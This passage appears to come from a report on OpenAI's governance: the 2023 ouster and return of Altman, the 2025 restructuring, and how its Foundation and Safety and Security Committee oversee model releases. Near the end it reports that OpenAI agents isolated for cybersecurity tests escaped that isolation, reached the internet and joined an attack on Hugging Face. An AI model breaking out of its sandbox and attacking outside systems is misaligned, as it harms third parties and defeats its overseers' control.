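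Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, was meanwhile trying to bring him and Brockman back. On Sunday, November 19, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear soon threatened to resign as well unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

By Monday, more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire any of them. At trial, Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). That is more than twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

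Employees also had a financial reason to want the company to survive intact. A sale of staff shares was pending, and OpenAI's reported value was $80 billion to $90 billion. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz thought the letter would have meant more if its signers had not stood to gain financially. This is a fair reason to discount the letter, but some employees had other motives. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

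Sutskever also signed the letter. He explained, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*).

On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Taylor, a technology executive, became chair of a new board with Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman did not initially rejoin the board, and Altman faced an investigation. OpenAI announced shortly afterwards that Microsoft had gained a non-voting observer on the board.

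### Who chose the new directors

Formally, the outgoing directors appointed their successors, as both Taylor and Altman said in court. But text messages released at the trial show that Altman consulted Microsoft's executives about candidates while he was negotiating his return. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, responded "strong, strong no" to one of them, the former Google Cloud head Diane Greene, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*.

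Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and to the investor Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. GeekWire reported that he had suggested Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation who joined the board in March 2024.

This shows that a company with no right to appoint directors could object to candidates because they were close to its rivals, a reason unrelated to OpenAI's charitable purpose. It doesn't prove that Microsoft chose the board. Nadella told the court that he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety." He wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. That is reasonable for an investor to want, but a charity's directors might have given safety expertise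 a higher priority.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI published a summary several paragraphs long. It never released the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

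The summary found that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal, that the November 17 statement had described the directors' reasons accurately, and that they had acted within their "broad discretion." But it also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." The directors had moved quickly, without warning the main people affected, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

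On the same day, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board. The board also adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

It is hard to rely heavily on the review because its two overseers, Taylor and Summers, owed their board seats to the settlement that restored Altman, and outsiders cannot compare the summary with the evidence. But Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt either overseer's independence, and the summary includes findings that favour the former directors. Those findings seem more credible because they came from a board that had just endorsed Altman.

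Later testimony strongly suggests that safety played some part in the dismissal. The summary concluded that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security," which some people have taken to mean that safety had nothing to do with it.

### What the witnesses added

Sutskever's memo included an allegation that Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed an internal safety review. If true, this was a matter of both candour and safety. Schizer, assuming the facts as Musk's lawyer put them, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. A board that cannot trust what it is told about safety reviews cannot oversee safety, whatever it thinks of a particular product. So WilmerHale's finding may be literally correct and still leave out why candour mattered so much at this company.

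Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She also said that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). McCauley described similar concerns and added that senior leaders had complained to the board.

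Murati's evidence is important because she supplied much of the case against Altman and then worked to bring him back. She testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person," and that he was sometimes deceptive with her, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her actions are consistent if she thought he was a difficult chief executive but that losing him in this way would be worse.

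Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings." The jury did not have to decide who was right, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

Sutskever's deposition also showed serious weaknesses in the directors' preparation. He had relied on Murati for claims that Altman's previous employer had pushed him out and that Brockman had been "essentially fired" from another company, and had not checked either claim with the people concerned. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. His memo suggested several people for the board to interview, but he did not recall the directors discussing whether to speak to any of them. He said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

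These admissions do not show that the allegations were false. When asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view about GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever said no, but that he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. He had little financial reason to damage OpenAI, since his stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026. But directors who plan to dismiss a popular chief executive should expect him to contest their evidence, and these directors had not tested it.

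### Did the structure fail, or did the directors?

Some people blame OpenAI's structure, which they say let employees and investors overrule a lawful decision that was the board's to make. If so, the decisive pressure should have come from whoever controlled the staff, money and computing power, and a better explanation from the directors would not have saved the decision. Others blame the directors for preparing badly and explaining too little. If they are right, even people who didn't particularly want Altman back should have found the case for firing him unconvincing, and better evidence should have kept some of the support the board lost.

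Toner's testimony fits the structural explanation well. She said Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" on how the directors could best serve the mission. The offer made the employees' threat more believable and gave Altman more leverage. Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, and that may well be true, but the offer had this effect either way.

The offer also undermined Toner's argument that destroying OpenAI might serve the mission. OpenAI's collapse might slow a dangerous project if its researchers dispersed, but if nearly all of them moved to Microsoft, they could continue the same work without a nonprofit board above them. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, and Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella told the court that if OpenAI imploded, "it all just doesn't disappear." By the Monday,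 holding firm would probably have meant losing control of the technology the board was supposed to govern.

Sutskever's reversal also supports the structural explanation. He changed sides because he thought the company would not survive, and nothing in his testimony suggests that he had come to trust Altman.

But several facts are hard to explain without blaming the directors. Even Shear, whom they had appointed, could not get evidence from them. They lost Murati's support even though she already knew much of the evidence. Nadella said he never got a clear account of what Altman had done, and called the affair "amateur city." He had an interest in the outcome, but the November 17 statement did lack detail. Sutskever, a senior executive, badly misjudged how employees would react to the removal of a co-founder. He had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

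The board's secrecy before the vote is easier to defend, because the directors needed four votes out of six and Sutskever feared that Altman would stop their discussions if he heard of them. Interviewing a dozen employees or warning Microsoft could well have given him time to do so. But the secrecy also meant that nobody outside the group was ready to defend the decision. When a board has to hide its deliberations from a chief executive, that executive will often be powerful enough to reverse its decision.

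This does not excuse the directors' silence afterwards. Altman could no longer prevent the vote after Friday evening, so they could have given Shear, Microsoft and the staff a fuller account. They may have wanted to protect Murati as a source, or worried about being sued. Their silence left others to supply the explanation. On Sunday morning, Scott emailed colleagues at Microsoft that the real cause was Sutskever's growing conflict with Altman (Internal Tech Emails, 2026).

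The directors seem to have lost support so quickly because of their own mistakes, and the structure left them with no other backing. Better preparation might have kept Murati and some of the researchers on their side, but it is much less clear that this would have been enough. WilmerHale had months, thousands of documents and the former directors' own accounts, and still found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Some employees would presumably have reached the same conclusion in November, particularly with a share sale pending and jobs at Microsoft on offer.

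### Making a dismissal last

OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, but to make the dismissal last, it needed a willing successor, enough researchers to carry on the work, and computing power. The board could appoint a successor, but the researchers could leave, and Microsoft provided the computing power. Microsoft did not need to withhold access to it, though Confino noted that it could have.

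Employees can walk out of any company, whether or not a nonprofit controls it. But directors of an ordinary company can sound out the largest stockholders before they dismiss a chief executive. If those stockholders back the decision, everyone else knows that it will probably stand and that a campaign to replace the board will fail. Nobody could overrule OpenAI's directors, so they were free to act, but they had to defend the decision alone because there was nobody whose support would have settled the dispute.

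In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyer played to the jury, Altman said that the directors had been legally able to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work," and he called this "its own kind of governance failure" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

The directors' formal power still gave them leverage in the negotiations, because nobody could force them to resign. The settlement kept D'Angelo on the board, left Altman off it and committed OpenAI to an investigation. Less than four months later, the investigation had ended and Altman had rejoined the board.

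## What did the 2025 restructuring of OpenAI change?

Nine months after Altman rejoined the board, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent much of the following year negotiating a different outcome. The nonprofit kept its power to choose the company's directors and received a much larger financial stake, but its mission now overrides stockholders' interests only on safety and security.

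### The December 2024 plan

Under the plan OpenAI (2024) published on December 27, its for-profit arm would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for some of those shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would hire its own leaders and staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The plan would, in effect, have made the nonprofit a very rich charity with a minority stake in an AI company.

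OpenAI restructured mainly to raise money. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. By late 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI said that investors on that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." It also complained that its board could not directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, and that the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the business.

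Investors had already put this pressure into their contracts. The $6.6 billion could turn into debt, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) quotes a court filing in which OpenAI said investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on further terms. If OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure, they could withdraw from certain funding commitments or take their money back with interest. The letter asks whether the board formally approved these terms. If it did, the directors helped create the pressure that OpenAI then cited as a reason for restructuring.

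### What the critics objected to

In April 2025, campaigners, academics and ten former OpenAI employees sent an open letter to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The signers included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

Their central argument was that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. Control of a leading developer serves that purpose directly, and they thought no sum of money could buy the same influence elsewhere. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. Delaware's highest court had held in 1991 that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. On this view, the plan would have been unlawful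 even if the nonprofit had received a fair price for its interest.

The signers also worried about who would enforce the mission. The attorneys general could protect it because a charity controlled the business. Once an independent public benefit corporation ran the business, enforcement would pass to stockholders, most of whom would want more profit.

The letter compared the plan with Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023. He had listed five safeguards: the nonprofit has control, directors have a duty to its mission, a majority of directors are independent and hold no equity, profits are capped, and AGI is reserved for the nonprofit to govern. The signers asked what had changed in sixteen months to turn these safeguards into obstacles.

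OpenAI essentially answered that it had to restructure to compete. Its rivals could offer investors and employees ordinary shares, and a developer that falls behind has less influence over how AGI turns out. The signers replied that making OpenAI more competitive helps the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead, and they cited reports of rushed safety testing to argue that it might not be. Whether it would be is hard for anyone to judge, and an attorney general is not especially well placed to do so.

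The signers were more persuasive about what investors needed. OpenAI had told the court that investors found its profit caps unfamiliar, but it had not explained why removing the caps also required removing the nonprofit's control. The board could already consider investors' interests when this served the mission, and was forbidden only to favour investors at the mission's expense. Later events support the signers on this point. Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion at the restructuring and $852 billion in May 2026, even though a nonprofit still appointed all the directors. By then, however, the nonprofit's control was weaker than the control investors had objected to.

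### The reversal of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation and drop its profit cap. Altman told employees that a cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." He expected the company to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and eventually perhaps trillions.

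Taylor and Altman both attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general's offices. Jennings's office gave the two attorneys general more of the credit, saying in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. Jennings had opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news reports of a conversion, and had hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. OpenAI never conceded that the original plan was unlawful. In a letter to Bonta later in May, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations.

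The critics were not satisfied, because the nonprofit could control a PBC whose directors had no overriding duty to the mission. In a second letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the existing for-profit arm's operating agreement put the mission first, while a PBC's directors would only have to balance it against other interests unless the new company's charter said otherwise. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the whole enterprise had clearly been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023, and urged the attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

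### What the Foundation received for the profit cap

Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated October 27, 2025. Jennings issued a matching statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

The Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI Group was initially worth about $130 billion, much more than the figure of about $30 billion that the press had reported in January 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, down from 32.5% before OpenAI's recent funding rounds, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI says all stockholders now own the same kind of ordinary stock and share in any increase in value in proportion to their holdings.

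The 2023 terms that Musk's expert witness described to the jury allow a rough comparison with the old cap. Under those terms, the nonprofit would have received about $6 billion of the first $275 billion that OpenAI paid out, and everything beyond that. With 26% of all payouts, the nonprofit receives more than it would have under the old terms until the total passes about $363 billion, and less after that. If payouts reached $1 trillion, it would receive $260 billion, compared with about $731 billion under the old terms. Annual increases in investors' targets and the claims of later investors would have raised the $363 billion threshold.

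The nonprofit gave up an enormous payment that depended on unlikely, extraordinary profits in exchange for a smaller one that is more likely and will come sooner. Taylor (2025) emphasised in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit would have major resources before AGI arrived. This is a sensible trade for a charity that wants to start making grants, but the cap was meant for the unlikely case of extraordinary profits. Altman had said in 2019 that the value AGI might capture was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have."

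A warrant, a right to receive more shares later, restores a little of what the nonprofit lost. The Foundation gets shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more the further the price exceeds that mark. OpenAI has not published the number of shares. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed over caution. That may be true, but the warrant probably has little effect on any one release, since it matures in 2040 and the Foundation's 26% stake already gives it a reason to want growth.

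The nonprofit also lost its special claim to AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had previously excluded AGI, so the nonprofit was free to decide not to sell it. The new contract extends Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent panel of experts must now verify the claim.

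### Class N stock and the Foundation's approvals

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N stock, a class of shares that carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also gives the Foundation's board the power to remove directors, but it describes only the appointment power as "sole".

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group's charter also lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Given the initial ownership stakes, if the Foundation opposed a removal, the other stockholders would need about 90% of the shares it did not own, and could not succeed without Microsoft. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Investors could remove a director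 they found obstructive, but could not take over the board this way. Removing a director would become somewhat easier if new share issues shrank the Foundation's stake.

As long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- amend the company's corporate governance guidelines;
- change the part of its charter that states the mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
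- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other stock that can vote in the election of directors, with some exceptions for one class of common stock;
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock.

These approvals protect the structure but do not cover the company's prices, products, lobbying, borrowing or choice of chief executive. They also do not stop the company from diluting the Foundation's 26% stake by selling ordinary shares. The memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give up the Foundation's Class N stock.

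### The safety rule and the committee that applies it

The attorneys general obtained their most important concession on the directors' duties. On "safety and security issues," OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest." OpenAI had to write this rule into the company's charter, as the critics had asked in May. On all other issues, the ordinary balancing rule for public benefit corporations applies.

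The Foundation applies the rule mainly through its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which OpenAI may not move to the company. The SSC oversees safety and security practices in the development and deployment of models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models," even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also agreed that the Foundation and the company would sign a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

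This is much stronger than the power to appoint directors, because the SSC can stop a release itself.

The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, who was the computer scientist Zico Kolter at the time of the restructuring, may not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The chair can attend all meetings of that board and its committees as an observer, and receives all the information its directors receive, including information about safety and security.

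### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors. All but Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. OpenAI justified the overlap by saying it would "avoid fragmented governance." The overlap makes coordination easier, but it also means that the Foundation's directors mostly appointed themselves to the company's board and would have to judge their own performance there.

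OpenAI agreed that, within a year, a second director would serve only the Foundation. California's text calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair, which suggests that an existing director would leave the company's board. Delaware requires at least two directors, including the chair, who do not serve the company. Under either version, most of the Foundation's directors could still sit on the company's board.

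Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer provides it with outside lawyers, a slightly odd arrangement because the training has to teach directors when to put the charity ahead of the company. OpenAI had not answered CalMatters' request for more detail on what would keep the Foundation independent when *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) was published.

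The rules on independence have a similar weakness, because OpenAI Group's board decides whether a director's relationships are compromising. A majority of the directors must be independent, which means that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Only independent directors may sit on the audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees. The 2019 rules barred directors with a financial stake from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, whereas the memorandum leaves such conflicts to the company's policies.

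### What OpenAI owes the attorneys general

OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, although Delaware law does not require public benefit corporations to report publicly. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter.

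The Foundation must also give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of its Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days do not begin until the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense, which helps a small state office assess a very large company. But the agreement gives the attorney general no veto, so the office would probably still have to go to court to stop a transaction. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

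The memorandum gives California's attorney general specific promises to enforce, in addition to the general duties of a charity's directors. California can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end it alone. It applies only to its two parties, so a member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken it can complain to the attorney general but probably cannot sue.

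| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | The nonprofit's board chose its own members and controlled the business directly | OpenAI did not specify; the nonprofit would have lost control | The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors |
| Whose interests may they weigh? | The mission came first; investors' interests counted only where they served it | Stockholders, people affected and the public benefit | The mission alone on safety and security; otherwise the same balance as in the 2024 plan |
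| Who gets the surplus? | The nonprofit, above the profit caps | Holders of ordinary shares, including the nonprofit | All stockholders in proportion; the Foundation began with 26% and a warrant |
| Who can enforce the duties? | The attorneys general and a few people with standing under charity law | For the company, only stockholders with enough shares | The attorneys general, over the Foundation and the restructuring agreements; large stockholders, over the company's duty to balance interests |

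### A model release and a price change under the new rules

Suppose OpenAI Group has a new model ready to sell. Its testers find the model is better than expected at breaking into computer networks, but not good enough at it for OpenAI's rules to forbid a release. Management wants to release it because a competitor will launch a similar model next week.

The Safety and Security Committee can ask for more tests, require tighter limits on what users can do with the model, or halt the release. Its members must not consider the revenue the company would lose. If the question reaches OpenAI Group's board, its directors must also ignore stockholders' losses. A director who also sits on the Foundation's board is in a more awkward position if they think the delay will reduce the value of the Foundation's stake by billions of dollars, since the Foundation could spend that money on its mission. The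 directors can certainly consider who would benefit from the model and whether the competitor is less careful. Someone who wants the release for commercial reasons can therefore make respectable arguments for it without mentioning profit.

If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee approved a release for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could in principle intervene, because the committee's members are directors of a charity. To do so, they would need to know what the committee had considered. Not For Private Gain sensibly recommended that the attorneys general require the committee to record its reasons when it makes each important decision.

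Suppose OpenAI Group wants to raise the price of a ChatGPT subscription from $20 to $25 a month. Management can probably decide this alone. If the board considers it, the directors may weigh the extra revenue for stockholders against the users who would lose access and the aim of spreading the benefits of AI widely. The SSC has no role, and the company does not need the Foundation's written approval. If the Foundation objected, it could complain to the directors or replace them.

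Before the restructuring, the nonprofit's board controlled the business directly, and the mission governed prices as well as safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, wanted decisions about both pricing and safety measures to continue to serve the nonprofit's mission. The ordinary balancing rule may not matter much for a small price rise, but it also covers lobbying against a safety law, unless OpenAI treats lobbying as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain regretted that the agreements did not explicitly extend the mission-only rule to lobbying.

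### What the agreements leave unclear

Nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices can tell exactly which decisions count as safety matters and which as ordinary business. The memorandum counts everything the SSC does as a safety and security matter, but the SSC's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and has not published in full. The published extract covers "model development and deployment." That should include how OpenAI trains and tests its models, but the strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release. It does not mention stopping a training run or the use of a model inside the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, a decision that could be classed as either safety or ordinary business.

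The contract behind the SSC's approval right is also secret. California was to receive a copy and any material amendments, but as of September 2026 OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its contents or whether it remained in force. The memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice," but that practice was not public either. The contract may set deadlines for the SSC's decisions, exempt minor updates to models, or specify how either side can end it. The memorandum forbids ending a different contract, under which the company supplies the Foundation with staff and technology, without the Foundation's consent. It does not protect the SSC's contract in this way, although the Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

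OpenAI was reportedly planning to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner, which could weaken these protections. Not For Private Gain wanted it to confirm that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would continue after the listing. Nothing in the memorandum ends them when the company goes public. The Foundation would have to approve any change that particularly harmed its Class N rights, and California would get 21 days' notice of any material change. The greater risk is probably that new investors ask for weaker rights and the Foundation agrees. Unless the Foundation's board has changed substantially by then, most of the directors making that decision would also be directors of the company seeking the investment.

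## Has the OpenAI Foundation controlled the company since 2025?

Eleven people sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and nine of them also sit on OpenAI Group's. This makes control hard to observe, because if the Foundation overruled the company, most of its directors would be overruling themselves. Sworn testimony suggests that the Safety and Security Committee, acting for the Foundation, has made the company release some models later than it otherwise would have. There is little other sign of control, but OpenAI publishes so little about the Foundation's oversight that this does not prove the Foundation has neglected it.

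### Who sits on the two boards

On July 21, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince would join both boards. Vélez founded and runs Nubank, the largest digital bank in Latin America. Vince runs BNY, an American financial company, and previously spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including time as chief risk officer. Quartz (2026) noted that OpenAI was moving towards a possible stock-market listing, and the two men's financial experience is useful for that. They are less obviously qualified to judge whether an AI model is safe. On the day OpenAI announced their appointment, it also disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

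Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on September 9. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human interests. He also contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He sits on the Safety and Security Committee but attends OpenAI Group's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

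In a post quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), Christiano wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." He joined the board even though he thought neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion."

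He also remains an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in this role he will recuse himself from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. That deals with the conflict of interest, but the government loses his help in evaluating other developers' models.

| Director | Background | Joined the nonprofit's board | Also on OpenAI Group's board? |
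|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both) | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce; runs Sierra | November 2023 | Yes |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Returned March 2024 | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | By March 2019 | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former president of Sony Entertainment | March 2024 | Yes |
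| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency | June 2024 | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University; chairs the SSC | August 2024 | No (observer) |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Investor; Global Infrastructure Partners | January 2025 | Yes |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank | July 2026 | Yes |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | July 2026 | Yes |
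| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | September 2026 | No (observer) |

Christiano's appointment gave the Foundation its second director who does not serve the company, about six weeks before the deadline in the restructuring agreements. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that graded OpenAI a year after the restructuring, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent." It also suspected that OpenAI made the appointment for public relations while under criticism over safety. Criticism may well have hurried the decision, but if OpenAI had only wanted good publicity, it would probably not have picked someone who said publicly, on the same day, that OpenAI was not on track.

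The campaigners are right that the change makes little difference to the votes. OpenAI created the second seat by enlarging the Foundation's board, and no dual director had to leave the company's board. Seven weeks earlier, it had added two directors who serve on both. A majority of the Foundation's eleven directors is six, so if Kolter and Christiano wanted the Foundation to replace the company's directors, they would have to persuade four people who also sit on the company's board to vote with them.

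The split between dual directors and Foundation-only directors is closer on the Safety and Security Committee. The committee had four members before Christiano joined. Kolter was then the only director who served the Foundation alone, so the other three must have been dual directors. Unless one of them has left, they outnumber Kolter and Christiano by three to two.

Kolter and Christiano are also the only AI researchers among the eleven. They can hear everything OpenAI Group's board discusses and speak up if they think a model is dangerous, but the voting directors are mostly executives and investors. The two researchers would therefore have to persuade directors who may not be able to check a technical argument themselves but who understand the competing commercial arguments very well.

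### The models that the committee delayed

The best evidence of real control is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript in its September review of whether OpenAI had kept to the restructuring agreements. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

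Kolter's account is significant evidence. He gave it under oath, and delays cost a company money when its competitors release new models every few weeks. His account also fits the committee's known formal position. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, relayed a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra, its most capable model at the time.

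But Kolter's published testimony does not name the models or say when or why the delays happened or how long they lasted. The committee has existed since 2024, so the two formal requests may have come before the restructuring. OpenAI also had an interest in showing the jury that the nonprofit was still in charge, though that is no reason to think Kolter's account was false.

The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything they would strongly oppose. They probably would not object to a four-day delay to finish a test. Their response to a three-month delay while a competitor launched a similar product would be much better evidence, but there is no public sign that the committee has asked for such a delay.

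The informal delays may be the more encouraging part of the testimony, because they suggest that the company waits for the committee to finish its review even when the committee has only asked a question. Executives who regarded the review as a formality could have released the model and sent the data later.

### Who does the overseeing

The committee's members are part-time, and Kolter also has a university post, so they would need help to check the company's work properly. When OpenAI's testers report that a model is safe enough to release, somebody has to read the underlying results, ask how the testers chose their tests, and perhaps repeat some of them. If the committee has no staff of its own for this, it depends on OpenAI for nearly all its information about the company.

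Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee OpenAI Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the people it named were hired to make grants or run general operations. It still had no chief executive in September. It may be growing, since it published a notice headed "Come build the OpenAI Foundation" in August, but its known hires so far suggest that it put grantmaking first.

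The company has to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this commitment. That seems a little harsh, because the support contract is secret and the committee could be using the company's employees or outside consultants without having announced it. Still, borrowed employees would be a poor substitute for the Foundation's own, since people who expect to return to the company's safety team next year may not want to embarrass the company.

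Bret Taylor's testimony made the gap look deliberate. Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He said that the public benefit corporation does the research and "ensures safety," and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization." Taylor chairs both boards, and under the restructuring agreements a committee of the nonprofit oversees safety and can overrule the company. Nobody expects the Foundation to run its own laboratory, but if Taylor thinks of it mainly as a grantmaker, he is unlikely to hire people to challenge the company's safety tests.

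The Hugging Face incident was the hardest test of this arrangement so far. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during cybersecurity tests found ways to communicate and to reach the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed testing on July 7. According to Not For Private Gain, it is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these earlier failures. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee its investigation afterwards. Either the company did not give its overseer information it needed, or the committee knew and should explain why the tests continued. The committee's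 power to halt a release may also have been poorly suited to this incident, because the agents did their damage before any release.

### Rules that the company sets for itself

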